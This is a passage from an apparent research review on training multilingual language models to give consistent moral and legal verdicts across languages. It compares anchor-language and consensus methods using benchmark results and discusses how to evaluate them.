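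DCO should protect English from a language in which the model is only guessing. The drop in English with equal strengths therefore suggests that the model was often confident and wrong in Swahili and Yoruba, or that it favored particular option letters regardless of the question. So confidence seems to be a poor guide to accuracy in the languages where the method most depends on it. Shared weights may also have contributed to the drop.

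Training also changes the anchor's answers when the anchor is set through the strengths. With English as the anchor, training changed 19% of the English answers and 54% of the Swahili ones. With Swahili as the anchor, it changed 34% of the English answers and 45% of the Swahili ones. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring these shares and reducing a language's strength if its answers change more than the developer intended. This check doesn't need an answer key, but the developer must already know which language's answers should stay the same.

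### Counting votes or adding confidence

Liu and colleagues also compared DCO with CALM, Wang and colleagues' method, which trains toward the answer with the most votes. They trained five models on MMMLU in twelve languages. Neither method had access to the correct answers or used an anchor, so this compares two ways of using every language. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Consistency, CALM | Consistency, DCO | Accuracy outside English, CALM | Accuracy outside English, DCO |
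|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | +10.6 | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | +2.7 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +1.4 | +5.3 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +3.0 | +9.4 | −5.0 | +7.6 |

DCO did better than CALM in every case. In English, CALM left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 2.2 points, while DCO raised it by 0.4 to 7.5 points.

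Liu and colleagues attribute CALM's weak results to noisy votes. A model may answer almost at random in a low-resource language, but that answer counts as much as any other. Suppose, for example, that a model gives the right verdict on 80% of two-way questions in each of three languages, and that its mistakes are independent across languages. The majority verdict will be right 90% of the time. Adding two languages in which the model guesses at random lowers this to 82%, barely better than using one good language alone. If votes were weighted by confidence and the model were truly undecided in the two weak languages, accuracy would stay at 90%.

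The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Liu and colleagues left Swahili and Yoruba out of the twelve languages because most of the models performed at chance in them. A milder form of the problem could remain, since Llama3.1-8B scored only 35% in Hindi, where guessing would give 25%. But the two methods also differ in their training loss, which may explain some of DCO's advantage. CALM trains on preference pairs of written responses, while DCO matches scores for fixed options, which is closer to how the benchmark measures accuracy.

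CALM did better in its own experiments, where only English, Chinese and French voted.

### When an anchor wins

In these experiments, an anchor language did better when the model was clearly more accurate in it than in the other languages, and a consensus held up when the model was about equally accurate in its best languages. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since the comparison by Elhady and colleagues covers two models from one family. The DCO experiment strongly supports the first half of the pattern but doesn't test the second, because it includes no pair of languages in which the model is about equally accurate.

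Other languages can become more accurate than the anchor, even when the anchor starts out clearly better. *Align to the Pivot* treats accuracy in English as an upper bound for the other languages, on the grounds that a mathematics problem should have the same answer in all of them. But when Elhady and colleagues trained their smaller model on pooled answers, its accuracy in Spanish reached 63.2%. Its accuracy in English had started at 52.4% and never passed 57.8% with any of the three targets, so the other languages evidently added something that English lacked.

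Pooling also lost surprisingly little with the larger model, which solved only 44% of the problems on average before training. This is probably because wrong numerical answers vary, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most samples are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a pool that was 44% right would train every language toward the wrong one. Consensus on a two-way question therefore needs languages that are right more than half the time on average, a much stricter requirement than in arithmetic.

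### Whose judgments make a language "more accurate"

All these comparisons used an answer key to determine which language should be the anchor. On a normative task, a developer has to use somebody's judgments instead.

English's lead over Hindi in the tests by Farid and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because each language had its own speakers as judges. Let $A(\ell,g)$ be the share of questions on which the model's verdict in language $\ell$ matches the usual verdict of group $g$. Training Hindi toward English brings the model closer to Hindi speakers' judgments only if

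$$A(\text{English},\,\text{Hindi speakers})>A(\text{Hindi},\,\text{Hindi speakers})$$

How closely a model's English verdicts match the views of English speakers doesn't show how much Hindi speakers would gain if the model gave the same verdicts in Hindi. Suppose the English verdicts match English speakers' views on 90% of questions and Hindi speakers' views on 65%, while the model's Hindi verdicts match Hindi speakers' views on 60%. Comparing each language with its own speakers suggests that English is 30 points better, but copying the English verdicts into Hindi would raise agreement with Hindi speakers by only five points.

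It would be safer to conclude that the same study doesn't justify using any language as the anchor. Taken literally, its scores against Chinese annotators' labels would make Russian the anchor for Chinese users.

If groups disagree, no shared verdict can match all of their views. Suppose the usual verdicts of English and Hindi speakers differ on 20% of questions. A model that gives the same verdict in both languages must disagree with at least one group on each of those questions, so its average match with the two groups cannot exceed 90%. The choice of target affects which group the model disagrees with. With an English anchor, all of the mismatches could be with Hindi speakers, while a consensus might divide them between the two groups, depending on which other languages are in the pool.

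A developer could avoid this by testing only on questions where all the groups agree. If English came out ahead on those questions, that would be good evidence for using an English anchor on similar questions, but much weaker evidence for using one on questions where the groups disagree.

Testing a model against the majority label ignores disagreement within a group. If 55% of Hindi speakers consider an act wrong, a model that always answers "wrong" scores 100%, while one that answers "wrong" 55% of the time scores only 55%. If such a test were used to choose a target, it would favour certainty, just as the reward does. Comparing the model's probabilities with the share of people who hold each view would avoid this, but it would require answers from many people per question, not a few annotators.

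The comparison also needs enough labelled questions to detect a lead. Detecting an 18-point lead, like the one English had in the larger Qwen model, would take about 60 per language. Detecting a four-point lead, roughly what English had in the smaller model, would take about 1,250, treating each language's results as independent. Asking the model the same questions in both languages should reduce these numbers. Still, when the choice between anchor and consensus is close, a small panel of native speakers may be unable to tell whether an anchor is better.

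Accuracy is easier to establish for legal questions that state the jurisdiction. A German lawyer can check a model's answers about a flat in Berlin against German law, whatever language the answers are in. Every language then has the same grader and the same standard, which the moral comparison lacks. The best anchor language might be German for questions about Berlin and Polish for questions about Warsaw, even when users ask in English.

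## Whether training for agreement improves moral and legal judgment

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and Hindi, each with two possible verdicts. It is right in both languages on 50 questions, wrong in both on 20, and right only in English on 30. Training that resolves the 30 disagreements without changing the other answers raises consistency from 70% to 100%. Average accuracy across the two languages starts at 65% and could end anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many disagreements are resolved correctly.

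Training for agreement usually improved results in mathematics, but the two reasons to expect the same in moral and legal judgment rest on assumptions that many normative questions don't meet. The first reason is that errors that differ between languages can cancel out, and the second is that knowledge a model has in one language can reach the others.

### When errors cancel out

The idea that errors cancel out goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his result for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter (here, each language) picks the correct option more than half the time, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as voters join.

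Contested moral questions may not have a correct answer, in which case a majority vote has no error to remove. Even if one option is correct, developers have no agreed way to check that the model favours it more than half the time, and if it doesn't, voting makes the verdicts less accurate. Developers can check this on questions where nearly everyone agrees on the answer, but the model may still do no better than chance in a language it barely understands.

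Legal questions that name the jurisdiction usually have a correct answer, but a model's errors in different languages are unlikely to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never influence each other still make similar mistakes if they share evidence or concepts. The same applies to a model's answers in different languages, because they come from shared weights and training text.

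Shared causes of error can cancel the whole benefit of voting across languages. Suppose that in each language a model is right 95% of the time on 70 out of 100 questions, and 45% of the time on the other 30, which contain a misleading detail. Its average accuracy is 80% in every language. If its errors were independent, a vote among three languages would be right 90% of the time. Because the same details mislead it in every language, the vote is right only 82% of the time. With 15 languages, accuracy falls back to 80%, and with many more it approaches 70%, since the majority then gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong.

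*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found this kind of overlap between separate models. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) tested voting across languages on a task with two verdicts, classifying a proposed answer to a question as correct or incorrect. Guessing would score 50%. Voting lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 58.6% to 49.0% on a test of cause and effect, and from 67.0% to 50.4% on a test of what a pronoun refers to. It raised scores by about a point on the other tests.

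Fu and Lu got better results by showing the model its conflicting judgments and the reasons for each, then asking it to judge again. This raised the two scores to 63.4% and 72.9%, and also raised consistency. A developer could train a model on the reviewed answers instead of the majority's, though Fu and Lu didn't do this. On a moral question, the review would at least bring out a consideration that the model had noticed in only one language.

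### When knowledge spreads

Legal knowledge can transfer between languages, but the results vary by model. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* describes a 2026 experiment that trained small classifiers on the German text of Germany's road traffic regulations and tested them on questions in English. One model's F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.84, while another's fell by 0.15. The models also trained on some English questions and answers, so the German text may not explain the whole gain.

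For moral questions, it matters what agreement training spreads between languages. The knowledge that lets a model recognize the question about the Badjao as demeaning should reach every language. But if the model has learned from one language's text that a couple must marry before living together, agreement training could spread that norm in the same way.

No published experiment appears to have used an agreement loss or a consistency reward to make a model's moral or legal verdicts match across languages. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train models on these verdicts in other ways.

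### More consistent and easier to sway

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to argue well about moral dilemmas, expecting this to improve its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. If the order changed which argument won, the pair counted as a tie.

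The researchers measured consistency by presenting the options in each of 680 ambiguous dilemmas in both orders. They measured what they call validity by testing whether the user's account of events swayed the model's judgment and whether the model's judgment matched the accepted moral of a fable.

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3 | 6.6 |
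| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

After training, the model was more decisive, but its judgment hadn't improved. When each party to a conflict told the story, it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, and it more often accepted the assumptions in a user's question. A larger model's scores for the same replies also showed this increase, at 4.3 points. Giving the untrained model four worked examples instead cut order effects more than training did, to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of replies.

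De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt, but they didn't test this directly. They trained one size of model, in English only, and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and validity.

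The experiment rewarded good arguments rather than matching verdicts, so it doesn't show that an agreement loss would make a model easier to sway. The lesson about measurement still applies, because the language of the prompt, like the order of the options, should not normally change the verdict. A model can also become more consistent just by becoming more certain. If it outputs "wrong" with probability 0.6 in each of two languages, answers sampled in the two languages will differ 48% of the time. At 0.9, they will differ 18% of the time, whether or not "wrong" is the correct verdict.

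Stability in one respect may not extend even to closely related tasks. After training, the same model changed its answer more often when the order of two human-written arguments was reversed, with the rate rising from 29.9% to 38.5%.

### How one language's labels affect the others

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, tested how moral training in one language changes verdicts in others. They translated English moral scenarios into Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and had bilingual annotators check the translations. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on correct labels in one language and tested it in all five. In a separate experiment, they corrupted the labels.

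The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, in the four languages that each model did not train on. The averages come from the published accuracies, because some of the published differences don't match those accuracies.

| Training language | Correct labels, sentences | Correct labels, paragraphs | Corrupted labels, sentences | Corrupted labels, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
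| English | +3.5 | +6.4 | −3.9 | −4.3 |
| Chinese | +2.7 | +11.5 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| Russian | +8.9 | – | −6.0 | −8.2 |
| Vietnamese | +6.3 | +12.3 | −2.0 | −7.4 |
| Indonesian | +6.8 | +14.9 | −3.5 | −7.9 |

(The missing figure is for a column that almost duplicates the English one, probably through a copying error.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages influence the others most, whether the effect is helpful or harmful. The results with correct labels partly support this. Training in Indonesian raised accuracy on Chinese paragraphs by 10.0 points, while training in English raised it by 3.2. But on sentences, training in Russian helped other languages more than training in either low-resource language did. The paper's claim that corrupted Vietnamese labels do the most damage to other languages contradicts its own figures. Corrupted Russian labels did more damage on both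 paragraphs and sentences, and corrupted Vietnamese labels did the least on sentences.

These results suggest that choosing an anchor involves two separate choices, which language supplies the target verdicts and which languages the training prompts are in. The untrained model was most accurate in English, at 88.3% on sentences, which is a reason to take target verdicts from English. But training on English prompts did comparatively little for the other languages. Most anchor methods already apply the target verdicts to prompts in those languages, and the experiment supports doing so.

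It also shows why the anchor's verdicts need checking before they are used to train a model in other languages. Training on corrupted Indonesian labels cut accuracy on Vietnamese paragraphs from 58.2% to 35.9%, although the training data included no Vietnamese.

"Accuracy" here means matching labels from English datasets. A model could score higher in Vietnamese because it understood the stories better or because it had learned American annotators' views, and these tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

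### Teaching the same order of values in every language

A developer can also get agreement without comparing languages, by training on the same answer key in each language. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) did this in *Geometry of Values*, using dilemmas that set two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. The right option depends on which value someone decides to put first.

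GPT-4o wrote 12,000 dilemmas in English, another model proposed corrections to about a third of them, and Google Translate put the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers then trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using either ordinary supervised training or DPO. For each pair of values, the model learned to choose the option that favoured one value over the other, without being instructed to.

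Before training, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. After training with either method, they reached at least about 98% accuracy on new synthetic dilemmas in every language, so verdicts in any two languages must have matched on at least about 96% of the dilemmas. With supervised training, accuracy stayed above 90% on 60 dilemmas written by people.

Stating the order of values in the prompt worked less evenly across languages. When told to put honesty above justice, GPT-5-mini did so in 92.2% of the Chinese dilemmas and 85.8% of the English ones, but only 61.8% of the Hindi ones. Without the instruction, it had chosen honesty in 64.5% of the Hindi dilemmas, so the instruction apparently made it slightly less likely to do so.

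High accuracy here shows only that the model follows an assigned order of preference, not that its moral judgment is good. The opposite order would have worked equally well as an answer key. Agarwal and Choudhury reversed a trained preference without further training on the new order. They subtracted the starting model's weights from the trained model's, separated out the part of the difference that made the model follow the answer format, and reversed the rest. For the larger model, this usually achieved at least 96% of the accuracy of full training.

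A company with a defensible rule, such as one that puts a patient's consent above a relative's wishes, could use this kind of training to make a model apply it in every language, but it would have to justify the rule on other grounds. Agarwal and Choudhury caution that their translations test whether a model handles a change of language, not whether a dilemma means the same thing in different cultures.

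### Reasoning in the user's language

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, reject English moral reasoning as a model for other languages. They argue that methods such as MAPO, which rewards solutions for resembling English ones, assume that good reasoning has the same structure in every language. That may be true of arithmetic, but cultures differ in the moral considerations they apply.

They make a similar objection to translated benchmarks, because a story set at Thanksgiving keeps its American context when translated into Korean. For their own benchmark, MCLASH, they had a language model adapt English scenarios to five other languages and asked native speakers to correct the results. A story about Amazon might become one about the Korean company Kakao. The benchmark has 1,852 situations and 9,260 descriptions of characters with particular values. The model being tested must say whether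 an action is acceptable from a character's point of view, answering yes, no or ambiguous. The character's priorities determine the right answer, so the test doesn't need a settled moral verdict.

MET is a two-step prompting method. The model chooses relevant considerations from a list of 37, which the researchers drew up with a moral philosopher, and then reasons from them in the user's language. The trained version, MET-D, adds another form of self-distillation. The model writes reasoning for synthetic dilemmas and trains only on the attempts that reach the right answer for the character, with equal numbers of each answer and of each language.

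| Model | Untrained, F1 | MET, F1 | MET-D, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

These averages cover all six languages of MCLASH. Qwen3-4B gained 3.5 points in the stronger languages (English, Chinese and Spanish) and 4.5 in the weaker ones (Korean, Hindi and Malay). On another dataset, which also allowed "ambiguous" as an answer, Gemma fell from 40.0 to 35.0. Lee and colleagues found that after training it answered yes or no too often.

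The training also reduced the drop in score from reasoning in the user's language. Forcing the untrained Qwen3-4B to reason in that language lowered its average score by 2.2 points. After MET-D, the model reasoned in the user's language and scored 2.0 points higher than the untrained model did when free to choose its reasoning language. The exception was Hindi, where the untrained model did best when it could reason in another language.

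Training on English alone lowered the score in English, and training on Chinese alone lowered it in Chinese, while training on some other languages helped. Lee and colleagues think that training on a single language may reinforce that language's cultural biases. If so, including several languages could improve moral judgment even without training the model to agree across them. But training on Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, and the languages with the most benefit to each other were similar in grammar or script, not in culture, so the cultural explanation is uncertain.

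MET-D lets the model reason differently in each language and checks only the final answer, which suits cases where different arguments can properly support the same verdict. Its benchmark adapts scenarios to each language, so it is better than translated prompts for measuring how well a model judges in each one. But it can't replace translated prompts for measuring whether the verdicts match, because when an adapted scenario replaces Amazon with Kakao, a change of verdict might come from the language or the company.

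### Court decisions in three languages

Legal verdicts can be checked more objectively, at least against what a court decided. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) published *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, a dataset of 85,000 cases from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. About 50,000 are in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian. Given the facts of an appeal, a model must predict whether the court dismissed it or approved it at least in part.

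*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) tested whether training in one language helps in another. The study used XLM-R, an older multilingual model that classifies text. In some versions, it added machine translations of every training case into the other two languages, labeled with the same outcome. The scores are macro F1, which gives approvals and dismissals equal weight.

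| Training cases | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test language only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| The other two languages only | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| All three languages | 68.9 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| All three, with translations | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| The same, plus translated Indian cases | 70.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Translated Indian cases only | 50.4 | 47.9 | 49.5 |

Italian gained most from training across languages. A model trained on no Italian cases predicted Italian outcomes better than one trained only on the few Italian cases available. Predictions for German and French were much worse when the model had no cases in that language, so cases from other languages worked better as a supplement to a language's own cases than as a replacement for them.

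The improvement from adding Indian cases is surprising because Indian law differs from Swiss law. Indian cases alone were almost useless for training. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the extra data and warn against treating the two legal systems as equivalent. The gains were also small compared with the variation between training runs.

This result is evidence that sharing data between languages can improve legal predictions under one country's law. It isn't evidence that an agreement loss helps, because the method didn't use one. Every translation was labeled with the court's actual decision, so the model was trained to predict that decision in each language. The study also didn't test whether the model predicted the same outcome for a given case in all three languages.

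Predicting whether the court will dismiss an appeal is also different from judging whether the appeal has merit. Since the court dismissed about 80% of these appeals, a model that always predicted dismissal would be about 80% accurate and perfectly consistent across languages, though its macro F1 would be only about 44.

### What to report beside consistency

A model can score high on consistency out of habit rather than judgment. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gives an example from a 2026 study that asked models about Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Qwen and Grok each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. But Qwen said yes about half the time, while Grok did so only 6% to 17% of the time. Random answers at these rates would match in all four languages about 12% of the time for Qwen and 61% for Grok. A model that hedges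 or refuses in every language is also consistent without showing judgment, so an evaluation should count such replies separately in each language. In the same study, Mistral said yes in 82% of its usable Romansh answers but refused 42% of the questions.

Measuring accuracy requires judgments collected from native speakers of each language, because labels translated from English reward a model for adopting English speakers' views. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* introduced one such dataset, UniMoral, which pairs dilemmas in six languages with annotators' choices and their moral and cultural profiles. Farid and colleagues used these choices to compare models with native speakers. Repeating their test in Hindi after agreement training would show whether a model had moved closer to Hindi speakers' judgments or only to its own English answers.

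*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) offers a way to separate consistency from accuracy on factual questions. It sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then tests whether a method makes answers match more often within each group. This works when two wrong answers can differ. With only two possible verdicts, a pair always matches if both are right or both are wrong, and never matches if only one is right, so no method can change the match rate within a group. The number of pairs in each group is still informative. If training moves disagreements mostly into the group where both answers are wrong, it has made the model more consistent but less accurate.

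Researchers should also report results for each language separately, including how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the example of 100 questions, the model begins at 80% in English and 50% in Hindi. If training settles 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly, both languages end at 70%. The average rises by five points, but English speakers get worse answers. Researchers should also report on abilities that agreement training might damage, since C-3PO made Llama more consistent but less accurate about individual countries.

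On contested questions, an evaluation should compare the model's confidence with how people's opinions are split, since a majority label doesn't show the split. Suppose 55% of Hindi-speaking annotators call an act wrong, and training raises the model's probability of "wrong" in Hindi from 0.60 to 0.97. The KL divergence from the annotators' distribution to the model's grows from 0.005 to 0.91 nats. A developer who can't afford enough annotators for every question could make this comparison on a few dozen of the most disputed ones.
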